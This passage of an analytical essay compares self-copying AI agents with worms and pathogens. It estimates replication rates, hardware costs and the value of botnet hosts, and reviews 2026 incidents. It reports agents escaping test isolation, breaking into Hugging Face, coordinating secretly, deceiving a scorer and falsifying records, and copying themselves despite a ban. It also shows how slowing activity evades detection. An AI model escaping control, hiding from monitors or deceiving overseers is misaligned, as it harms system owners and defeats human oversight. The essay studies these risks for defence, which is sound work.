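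Both calculations assume that copies succeed or fail independently, which may not be true of software. If ten releases rely on the same security flaw, one repair can stop all of them. For the same R, lines also die out more often when a few copies make most of the successors. Suppose one copy in ten lands in a poorly guarded data center and makes 20 successors, while the other nine make none. R is still 2, but more than 90 percent of lines die out, compared with 20 percent under the Poisson assumption.

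### Why growth stops

An outbreak slows as it uses up its hosts. Once a worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines, about half of its attempts hit machines it has already infected, and R falls by half. Growth ends when the uninfected share of vulnerable machines falls to 1 divided by the starting value of R.

Defenders can bring this about sooner by repairing machines themselves. To push R below 1, they must block more than 1 − 1/R of the attempts, the share in the last column of the table. Public health officials use the same formula to work out what share of people to vaccinate. Removing copies faster also works. In the example with 200 attempts per copy, finding each copy in less than half the time has the same effect as repairing more than half of the machines. 华尔街见闻 reports that Zhou and Freeman also recommend pushing R below 1 as a defense against AI worms.

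If nobody intervenes, the copies already running keep infecting new machines for a while after the outbreak stops growing. If a worm picks its targets at random and never infects the same machine twice, it eventually reaches a share 1 − q of the machines, with q from the equation above. That share is about 80 percent at R = 2 and 31 percent at R = 1.2.

The number of possible hosts depends on the size of the model. Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models they tested would fit on the best consumer graphics cards, which are far more common than data-center GPUs. As small models improve, the number of possible hosts grows, and R can rise even if computer security stays the same.

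R depends on the program and its surroundings, but an agent can also raise its own R by looking for a new way in after defenders close the old one. An ordinary worm or germ cannot do this on purpose.

### How fast copies could spread

R determines whether a population grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the time T between generations. The population doubles every T × ln 2 / ln R, so the doubling time is T when R = 2 and 3.8T when R = 1.2.

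The fastest well-known case is SQL Slammer, a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software in January 2003. It was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. In its first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90 percent of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines. An AI model is hundreds of millions of times larger, and someone or something has to install it.

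Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy. Installation would take far longer on the cheap Android television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested. They estimate 28 to 51 hours for a model with 9 billion weights and 71 to 150 hours for the one with 26 billion, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

The table compares these with the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, whose cases doubled every two to three days in many countries in late 2021. The last column shows the time needed for 20 doublings, which would turn one copy into about a million if hosts never ran out. The AI rows show the best case for the replicator, in which every copy makes another in each interval and nobody removes any.

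| | Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B on data-center GPUs | 54 minutes | 18 hours |
| Model with 9 billion weights on cheap devices | 28 to 51 hours | 23 to 43 days |
| Omicron | 2 to 3 days | 40 to 60 days |
| Model with 26 billion weights on cheap devices | 71 to 150 hours | 59 to 125 days |

In the second row's best case, one copy could become 8,192 in twelve hours, which is enough time for thirteen rounds of 54 minutes. That requires every attempt to succeed and every copy to immediately find another open machine with a suitable GPU. If a third of the attempts succeed, as in Palisade's runs with this model, the same thirteen rounds produce about 42 copies. Detection and failed searches would lower the number further.

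Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to double in days, which would be slow for a worm and about as fast as a pandemic. Defenders had no chance to organize while the Slammer worm spread, but they would have weeks to act against a population that doubled every two days, if they noticed it early.

### Renting computers

An AI agent can also rent the machines it runs on. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. Such an agent needs to start running somewhere its makers do not control, obtain money or computing power, and keep its copies running while people try to remove them.

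The first of these steps is hardest for the most capable systems, because leading companies guard their weights. Air and colleagues add that such a system might need a lot of specialized hardware. They mention workarounds, such as training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs or switching to a different model. Either would make replication easier, but the copies would be a different system from the one that escaped.

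For an agent that rents its hardware, R depends on how much each copy earns relative to its rent. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-center GPU that they say costs $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a copy has to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and it can pay for a second copy only out of what it earns beyond that.

The total income available to rogue agents limits how many can run. If they earned $100 million a year in total, by honest work or by fraud, they could rent about 5,700 to 11,400 A100 GPUs. To double that number they would have to double their income, which gets harder as they multiply, because copies of the same model offer the same services to the same customers or try the same frauds on the same victims. A computer worm likewise stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable machines.

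The models in AISI's tests were much worse at keeping a rented machine than at getting one. Renting creates an account, which the provider can close, and a record of payments. Stealing a machine avoids both, but its owner can still switch it off.

### Two million television boxes

A self-replicating AI could avoid renting computers by hijacking cheap devices, but these supply little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimated how much such devices could supply from the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers.

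They assumed every device was a television box of the kind they had tested. Fifteen of these could run one copy of the model with 26 billion weights, so two million could run about 133,000 copies. Together, the two million boxes would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many data centers use for AI.

华尔街见闻 reports their total as 80,000 tokens a second, but at the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce only about 52,000. To reach 80,000, each copy would have to produce 0.6. The difference may arise because the boxes work in sequence, each handling two layers of the model, so a group could process several texts at once and keep more of its boxes busy. If 80,000 tokens a second is equivalent to 40 chips, then 52,000 is equivalent to 26.

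Both totals are small. Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, so anyone with $4,000 could rent this much computing power for a day. Criminals already controlled a botnet of that size without any AI on the devices. Data center hardware that matched the computing power the botnet could have given a language model would take up less than one small room.

虎嗅网 warns against concluding that the risk is small, because a slow program spread over many devices may still be hard to find and remove. The copies have no central server, and unplugging one device would stop at most one copy in 133,000.

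### Agents that copy only their text files

An agent that copies itself without its model avoids most of these difficulties. *Personality self-replicators* puts the files that define a typical OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. Even with a history and a task list, they would upload in about a second. The agent then needs a server, which some companies offer for free, and a few commands to install OpenClaw. According to the essay, current models could easily do all of this. One reader objected that websites are good at detecting bots, and that most agents the reader had used could not pass an ordinary CAPTCHA.

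An agent's main expense is running its model, because it pays an AI company for every token. People have already had agents try to earn money through prediction markets, freelance jobs and new cryptocurrencies. Many of these attempts failed, and hype makes the successes hard to verify, according to the essay. Later agents will probably compete well on tasks they can do, the essay says, because they can work for much less than a person. Another reader, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, doubted that stolen cryptocurrency could pay for many copies of an expensive model. That reader also found the agent passive and said it seldom acted without asking first.

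These agents can evolve more easily than copied weights. Hintze's programs stopped working after almost any change, but a text file that describes an agent's character and habits can change freely and still work. An agent could rewrite the file on purpose to make its copies better at spreading. The versions that spread best would then become the most common, whatever their first owner had asked for.

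A thousand such agents may still depend on one company's model. The essay's author thinks openly available models are too weak at long tasks to replace the leading commercial ones here, which gives the few companies that sell the leading models a great deal of control. To use that control, the companies would have to find the agents' requests among tens of trillions of tokens a day, and the agents would try to blend in. In the discussion below the essay, the author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at under 20 percent, excluding scams started by people.

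### What large numbers are good for

The power of a large population depends on whether its work can be divided. At 0.39 tokens a second, one group of television boxes writes about 25,000 words a day. All 133,000 groups would write more than three billion, which is plenty for sending fraudulent messages or guessing passwords. But a problem that needs a million tokens of reasoning in sequence would take one group a month, and the other groups could not speed it up unless they could split the problem.

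More copies also mean more tries. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of 500 copies would almost certainly solve it. But copies with the same weights tend to fail in the same places, and more copies will not help if the model cannot solve the problem at all. *AGI Ruin*'s main example requires a system that can design molecular machinery, so even a hundred thousand copies of a model without that ability would not be enough.

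An AGI can also do harm without replicating. The one in that example never copies itself, so its R is zero. An R above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for premise 3, that one failure is enough for global disaster.

Copying makes a system harder to remove, which gives it time. Without being told to, some agents in Palisade's experiments downloaded the weights they needed from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. A population of weak copies could use the same method to switch to a better model whenever a company published one small enough for the population's machines. But the new model would have its own training and might refuse to continue.

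## What goal-directed action adds to copying

Defenders can estimate a worm's R without predicting how it will react to them, but an estimate for a system with strategic agency has to include the system's reactions.

### How a planner deals with opponents

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the ability into two parts. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward an objective. It has strategic awareness if that model also covers what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, such as what would happen if somebody tried to turn the system off. Forest fires and thermostats do not plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness.

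Suppose an agent that can both copy itself and pursue goals has spread to some of a company's computers, and the company's security staff want to remove it. The agent starts with a model of what the staff can see and what sets off their alarms, and uses it to predict how they would react if a hundred machines began copying large files on the same night. It can then avoid that reaction by copying slowly, imitating normal traffic or doing nothing for a month. If it needs something that only a person can provide, it can persuade, pay or deceive someone. If the staff block it anyway, it can compare what happened with what it expected and change its method.

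Current agents already do some of this. In Palisade's chain, the agent found a different weakness in each machine. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. Waiting is much harder to detect, because a system that is lying low behaves just like a harmless one.

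### Why R then depends on the defenders

In the earlier example, each copy makes 200 attempts and 1 percent succeed, so R is 2. If the program is a worm that relies on a single flaw, and defenders repair that flaw everywhere, R drops to zero.

An agent in the same position notices the failures and spends a quarter of its time finding a second flaw as common as the first. That leaves time for 150 attempts, so R is 1.5 and the population keeps growing. If the agent passes its notes to its successors, they can skip the search, and R returns to 2. The rule that defenders must block a share 1 − 1/R of attempts assumes that a blocked attempt is lost. If an agent redirects its blocked attempts, defenders have to block more, and in the worst case close every route the agent can find.

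Hiding changes R in another way. Suppose bursts of activity are easier to detect, so a copy's daily chance of removal rises with the square of the number of attempts it makes that day. The table compares two speeds, again assuming that 1 percent of attempts succeed.

| | 20 attempts a day | 10 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of removal | 10% | 2.5% |
| Average life of a copy | 10 days | 40 days |
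| Attempts per copy | 200 | 400 |
| R | 2 | 4 |
| Time for the population to double | 7 days | 9 days |
| R if defenders become twice as good at detection | 1 | 2 |

The agent doubles its R by working at half speed, and gives up little growth. When the defenders improve, the slow population still grows while the fast one stalls. This advantage disappears if every attempt carries the same risk of discovery, because a copy would then make 200 attempts on average at any speed. A human author could also write a slow worm, but would have to guess the best speed in advance, while an agent can adjust its speed as it learns how closely people are watching.

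Planning can also lower R. Each copy gives people another chance to discover the agent, so it might do better with one well-hidden copy than with a thousand. A low R is reassuring in a pathogen, but a strategic system might keep R low by choice and raise it later.

The defenders plan too. An agent that predicts people badly gains little from trying to outmaneuver them, and may reveal itself. How much strategic agency adds to copying therefore depends on whether the system predicts and plans better than the people and programs working against it.

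### Contamination, bombs and germs

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage can be enormous but is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to contain and clean up, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A power-seeking AI would work against the cleanup, possibly with more intelligence than the people doing it.

This bears on premise 3, that one failure is enough. People recover from most technological failures because the failure doesn't respond to the repair. Carlsmith argues that an AI that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it won't resist when people step in. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened everyone.

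In a footnote, he grants that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (the runaway molecular machines that Joy feared) are closer to AI than contamination is, because they are built to replicate. But he says they still lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Germs evolve resistance to drugs without foresight.

Carlsmith's version of the contrast emphasizes resistance to correction, which the proliferation argument depends on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a shorter version, that a bomb cannot decide whom to strike. This difference is less important because some ordinary weapons do select targets in a limited sense, such as a heat-seeking missile or a land mine that only a heavy vehicle sets off. Neither responds to the people who come to disarm it.

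Both comparisons describe what a hostile planner would be like. They give no reason to expect that an AI would become one.

### Why survival and copies would serve most goals

The usual reason is instrumental convergence, an argument made by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and by Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to this argument, an AI with almost any goal has reason to pursue the same few sub-goals, because they help with nearly everything. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a sceptical article, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," and gives as examples an AI that makes paperclips and one that forecasts the weather.

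A system pursuing a goal can have reason to copy itself even if it has no fear of death or liking for power. Staying on is useful because the system can't work toward its goal when switched off. Money and computers are useful because they allow it to carry out more plans. A copy serves both purposes, as a backup if people switch off the original and as an extra worker. It also has an advantage over a hired helper because it starts out with the same goal.

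The word "most" comes from counting outcomes. Suppose an AI can reach ten final outcomes, one by accepting shutdown and nine by staying on. If its goal ranks the ten at random, its favorite has a 90 percent chance of requiring it to stay on. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into theorems, but Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that they have not succeeded.

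One weakness, visible in the example, is that engineers train an AI on particular tasks rather than drawing its goals at random. They can also reward it for accepting shutdown. This training might fail, but the case for danger would then depend on evidence about training rather than on a count of possible goals.

The argument also shows only that copies are useful, not that they are worth the resources they use. A second copy wouldn't help an agent look up a train time, but it might help a lot if the agent had to keep a company's website running for a year, particularly if somebody kept shutting its servers down. The incentive to copy should therefore grow with the length of the task and the amount of interference. In 2021, Carlsmith, who regards the power-seeking argument as the core of the case for concern, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about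 5 percent. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

### Agents that copied themselves under pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents copy themselves when the instructions don't mention copying. They ran 21 models as services on a cluster, a group of computers managed by software that starts and stops copies of a service on command. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations.

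In the first scenario, the agent had to keep its workload healthy while requests piled up. Three copies were enough, and the researchers counted any more as overuse. In the second scenario, an automated process kept shutting down copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. Starting more copies of the same service did not help for long, because the process removed those too. The agent could succeed only by setting up a separate service that the process did not touch. The researchers called this an escape.

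The table gives the number of trials out of ten for some of the models.

| Model | Copied itself under load | Made too many copies under load | Copied itself under threat | Made too many copies under threat | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
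| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The instructions make this hard to accept as a claim about AI systems' own goals. In the second situation, the researchers told each agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available and that it had to take appropriate measures if copies disappeared. They also gave it the command for starting copies and counted an escape as completing the task.

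Some of the copies were also incomplete. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o stayed on their makers' servers, so the copies included only the software around the model.

The overuse figures are better evidence of something going wrong, but they look more like poor judgment than a drive to multiply. Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every trial under load and in none under threat, while Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly the reverse. A steady drive would not produce that pattern. Models in the Qwen3 family also overshot somewhat less under load when they reasoned step by step before acting, whereas more reasoning should help a model that is trying to spread.

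In a variation on the load test, Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied, but in their reported results Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials. If those results are right, this is the study's most worrying finding, because the agent broke an explicit ban.

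The researchers then threatened to shut down and replace any agent that failed. They report that this restored some of o4-mini's copying, but the increase was only from two trials in ten to three, which could easily be chance.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's February update of a report first published in 2025, presents the same threat test with some further models and is best read as part of the same body of evidence. Its records of individual runs are more informative than the totals. One agent raised the number of copies to eleven and saw that the process kept removing them. It then changed its method, creating a separate service from the same software and checking that it was running. Qwen2.5-72B behaved much like an ordinary worm. It requested nine copies, waited a minute while the number fell, and requested nine again.

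### The break-ins of 2026

Events in 2026 gave stronger evidence because no researcher had designed them to provoke overreach. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. Agents got out, found login details that users of other services had exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI says this was a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

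For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the records on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They were trying to get a passing score anyway by using Hugging Face's systems to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

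The agents were modeling an opponent incorrectly. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive it, including ways to falsify the records. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have submitted their answers at once. The investigators also found that the agents' stated reasons for tampering always concerned the scorer and never human reviewers.

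The defence also went badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and that staff on duty decided the test did not have to stop. After a later outage, OpenAI removed the compromised software, fixed the flaw and restarted testing on July 7. By the next day, new agents had set up another message board by a different method, and agents soon found another flaw. The new agents were not reacting to the repair, which was made before their runs began, but the result for the defenders was the same as if they had been.

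Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models were reckless and biased toward reading evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

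One of the four models, an internal research system, stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns that this may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran the episode from earlier points. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the hints that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

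Such behavior also occurred outside hacking tests. METR's May 2026 study of four AI companies had already documented agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Overreach is not yet a wish to survive

People soon disagreed about whether the OpenAI agents had gone "rogue". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses an article that denied it, and calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. The agents did go rogue in the sense of breaking rules and deceiving a scorer to finish a task, but the evidence suggests that they didn't have a lasting aim of their own, which a stricter definition would require.

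All of these agents were pursuing goals that people had given them. Some of the OpenAI agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. A system whose goal was its own survival would have refused. The agents often gave up little, since many believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget. Carlsmith's definition of planning allows for a system that plans skillfully once it has a task but has no continuing objective the rest of the time.

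Defenders of the proliferation argument can answer that a task is enough to give a system reasons to survive and gather resources. Even a system told to fetch coffee has to stay on until the coffee arrives. A task such as keeping a service available or earning money never finishes, so those reasons last as long as the task does. Copying can also prolong a task. Each machine in Palisade's chain passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so the instruction would have outlived the machine that first received it.

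I find no flaw in that answer as far as it goes, but it covers less than premise 3 needs.

It shows how a system could cause serious damage without any built-in drive to survive. For one failure to kill everyone, the system would also have to keep working against everyone's efforts to stop it, including those of the people who set its task. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence became clear, and nothing in the 2026 incidents resembles a long campaign against human control.

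### Whether a misaligned AI would want copies

A copy is useful to an AI only if it works toward the same goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) uses a related point to object to the standard story about self-improvement. As Salib summarizes that story, an AI that can improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Each improved version then improves itself again until nobody can control the result. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

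Salib, a law professor, replies that the AI would face the same problem that people face now. It could not be sure that a more capable successor would keep the AI's goals, and a successor with other goals would be a dangerous rival. Salib adds that the AI could not count on undoing the mistake, because the changed system would try to preserve its new goals.

The objection is much weaker against plain copying, because an exact copy of the weights keeps whatever goals they contain. Running the same model on more or faster computers raises no new alignment problem either.

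The concern applies again when the available machines are too small for an exact copy and the AI has to use a different model, because it would then be trusting a successor that it had no reliable way to align. Goals that refer to the system itself cause problems even when the copies have identical weights, since two copies that each want a passing score for their own run want different outcomes.

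Salib, on the Lawfare podcast, expects the danger to be lower if an AI can recognize the risk of self-improvement before it can improve itself. A reckless system might see the risk and go ahead anyway, much as Mythos 5 went ahead despite signs that its surroundings were real. A reply in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* raises two other difficulties, that an AI might be able to take over before it could build a successor that shares its values, and that AI companies will have their models work on self-improvement whatever the models would prefer.

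### Whether the copies would cooperate

Even copies that start with identical weights soon differ in their tasks and in what they have seen. They may compete for the same computers or get in each other's way. Such conflict would hardly affect simple spread, since germs multiply without cooperating, but it would make it harder to carry out a shared plan, such as hiding a large population of copies or overpowering the people trying to remove them.

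The OpenAI agents are the best evidence so far that large groups can manage this. OpenAI started them all, so they had not copied themselves, but most ran on the same research model. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that divided up the work, recruited volunteers for risky experiments and handed their notes to successors. They also describe agents that overwrote each other's work, and one that accidentally impersonated another. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

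Cooperation was easier in this case because the agents had a common interest in fooling the same scorer, and because OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when it gave them a tool for doing so. Copies with conflicting tasks might behave differently.

Cooperation also gave the group a weak point. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process had killed them. They included the main coordinators of the attack, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later.

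## AI compared with an engineered pathogen

Two laboratories, in Atlanta and Novosibirsk, still keep the smallpox virus, as Breman notes in *Smallpox* (2021). The virus while frozen is as inert as plutonium in a vault, but once in a person's lungs it multiplies and spreads to other people without anyone's help. Self-replication therefore distinguishes AGI from bombs and stored pathogens, but not from an outbreak.

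An AI model's weights are as inert as a stored pathogen until somebody runs them, so the fair comparison is between a running AI and a released pathogen. But a stored pathogen gets out only through an accident or a person's decision, while a running AI that is still contained can look for a way out itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Point by point

| | Released pathogen | Self-copying AI agent |
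|---|---|---|
| Copies into | Living bodies, and for some bacteria soil and water | Computers with enough memory to run the model |
| Time per copy | From 20 minutes for a bacterium in rich broth to two weeks or more between smallpox patients | About an hour in the fastest chain so far, and days on cheap devices |
| Needs | Nutrients and a tolerable temperature, or a host's cells | Electricity, working chips and usually a network |
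| Changes through | Random mutation and selection | Changes of method, and notes left for later copies |
| Shows itself by | Symptoms and laboratory tests | Network traffic, very large files and busy chips |
| Defenders remove it with | Vaccines, drugs and isolation | Repairs to security flaws, wiped disks and the off switch |

Speed looks like the AI's clearest advantage over a pathogen, though their ranges overlap. Breman puts smallpox's incubation period at 14 to 17 days. At the pace of Palisade's chain, an AI could complete more than 370 rounds of copying in that time if every attempt worked and vulnerable machines never ran out. But bacteria can divide faster than that chain copied itself, and an AI copies itself far more slowly onto cheap devices.

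Copies of an AI are easier to remove from computers than a pathogen is from people. An owner can switch off an infected machine, wipe it and restore the data from a backup, but a doctor can't do that with a patient. All the copies also depend on power grids and networks that people run. People could shut those down, though the damage would be ruinous, whereas they have no such option against a virus that lives in human bodies.

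The rows on change and detection need more than a table, because both depend on what happens when defenders act.

### How health workers eradicated smallpox

Smallpox killed about 30 percent of the people who caught its severe form. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, it aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each country's population. That plan failed where smallpox was worst. In India and in West and Central Africa, health workers gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, but smallpox kept spreading because much of the vaccine was of poor quality. At most a tenth of the vaccine in use in affected countries met WHO's standards.

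Health workers in Nigeria then refined a method called ring vaccination, which concentrates on the people around each patient. As Breman describes it, teams went from village to village looking for cases. They isolated each patient at or near home, brought food, and hired a guard to watch day and night until the scabs fell off. They traced and vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and also vaccinated the residents of neighboring houses and of villages within five kilometers. They telephoned or telegraphed the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and those the patient had visited since. At one point 150,000 people were doing this work in the Indian subcontinent.

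If a patient would have infected five people and the ring protects more than four on average, R falls below 1 and the outbreak dies out, even if millions of people elsewhere have no protection. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues modeled such outbreaks in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (2004) and found that the method can succeed if doctors diagnose cases quickly, though even a contained outbreak may take a long time to subside. The last natural case of severe smallpox occurred in Bangladesh in October 1975, and the last of the mild form in Somalia two years later.

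The virus could not respond to any of this. A strategic opponent would have noticed that the teams were looking for a rash and found a way to spread without one. It could have sent carriers past the five-kilometer line before a team arrived, or attacked the vaccine factories. Smallpox did sometimes spread over long distances. Dozens of cases spread from the railway station at Tatanagar through surrounding Indian states, but only because infected people happened to take trains, and this stopped once workers tracked cases there more closely.

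Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate because it had no silent carriers, no animal host, and a rash distinctive enough for the public to recognize. Influenza has no plan either, but nobody has come close to eradicating it, because people spread it before they feel ill and birds carry it around the world. The smallpox campaign is therefore good evidence that a replicator without a plan cannot change its behavior to get around a well-designed response, but whether such a response exists depends on the pathogen.

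### Evolution against a countermeasure

Pathogens can still adapt to a defense through mutation and selection. One of the best-measured cases began in 1950, when researchers in Australia released myxoma virus to control wild European rabbits. The virus is nearly harmless to its natural hosts in South America, but the original strain killed 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022).

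The virus soon became somewhat less deadly. The original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days, which gave mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus from its skin. Rabbits with milder strains lived longer, so those strains reached more new hosts. They became the most common strains within two years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, even though people were still releasing deadly virus. Most strains collected between 1951 and 1980 still killed 60 to 95 percent of the laboratory rabbits infected with them.

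Meanwhile the rabbits became more resistant to the virus. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combines 37 trials in which researchers infected wild Australian rabbits with known strains. Resistance rose quickly for ten years, stalled for another ten to fifteen, then rose again after Australians introduced a flea that carries the virus. By 1961, the original strain killed only 71 percent of infected rabbits from one district in Victoria.

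The rabbits' resistance put selection pressure on the virus, which eventually evolved to counter it. By the 1990s, Australian strains were causing a different disease in laboratory rabbits, in which the immune system collapses and bacteria overrun the organs. Kerr and colleagues tested strains collected about two decades later. For three of the five strains in their first trial, no infected rabbit survived beyond day 13. Strains in Britain evolved to cause a similar disease with almost none of the same mutations, so different sets of mutations can produce similar effects. Kerr and colleagues describe the process as an arms race, but Cooke and colleagues doubt that it was one in the strict sense.

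So selection can defeat a defense that nobody designed the virus to overcome. But this took decades, and selection favored whatever spread best at the time. The first big change made the virus less lethal, which an opponent trying to exterminate rabbits would not have chosen. Kerr and colleagues suspect that the later rise in lethality is partly a side effect of selection for spread, because a virus that causes less inflammation in the skin lasts longer there and spreads better, and in some strains the same trait wrecks the rabbit's defenses.

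Pathogens also evolve resistance to some countermeasures much more readily than to others. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, point out that resistance to a drug usually appears soon after doctors start using it, while resistance to a vaccine is rare. They give two reasons. Drugs treat infections that are already large, while vaccines usually work before the pathogen has multiplied. Drugs also tend to attack the pathogen at one or a few points, while the immunity from a vaccine attacks it at many.

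Invented numbers show how much the two reasons matter. Suppose a patient carries ten billion germs, and one in a hundred million has a mutation that defeats a given line of attack. A drug with one target then leaves about 100 survivors to multiply. If the treatment attacks three independent targets, a germ needs all three mutations at once to survive, and the chance that any of the ten billion has them is about one in a hundred trillion. If immunity acts when there are only a thousand germs, the chance that any of them can escape a single line of attack is one in a hundred thousand.

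Natural selection is poor at producing abilities that need several changes which don't help on their own, because it favors a change only if it helps immediately. An agent that plans can take steps that only help later. Breaking into a computer, moving the weights there and installing the software produce a copy only when combined, and Palisade's agents could carry out all three because they were working toward the last step.

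### Mirror bacteria

People survived smallpox and some rabbits survived myxoma, which suggests that a replicator that cannot plan will not kill an entire species. Mirror bacteria are the best reason to doubt that this holds in general.

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, but a laboratory might. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, though nobody has yet assembled a living bacterium, mirror or ordinary, from nonliving parts.

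In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in the *Science* paper *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had hoped to build such bacteria one day, and most had begun as sceptics about the danger. The group wrote that it could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It recommended that nobody create one, even with built-in safeguards against its spread.

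The worry about infection is that immune systems might not respond well to mirror bacteria. The body's first line of defense detects bacteria when its receptors bind to molecules that bacteria typically carry. These receptors have a handedness, so mirror versions of those molecules would mostly not fit. The slower second line, which makes most antibodies, needs a signal from the first. It also needs immune cells to cut up the invader's proteins and display the fragments, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. A mirror bacterium would not need toxins or any special means of invasion to cause an infection. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep growing.

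Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare how a mirror bacterium might evade the immune system with two inherited disorders, one that blocks many of the signals from immune receptors and one that stops immune cells from displaying fragments of microbes. Each causes severe infections from early in life, and at least 40 percent of patients die despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables, though Cooper and Sweere say the analogy is imperfect.

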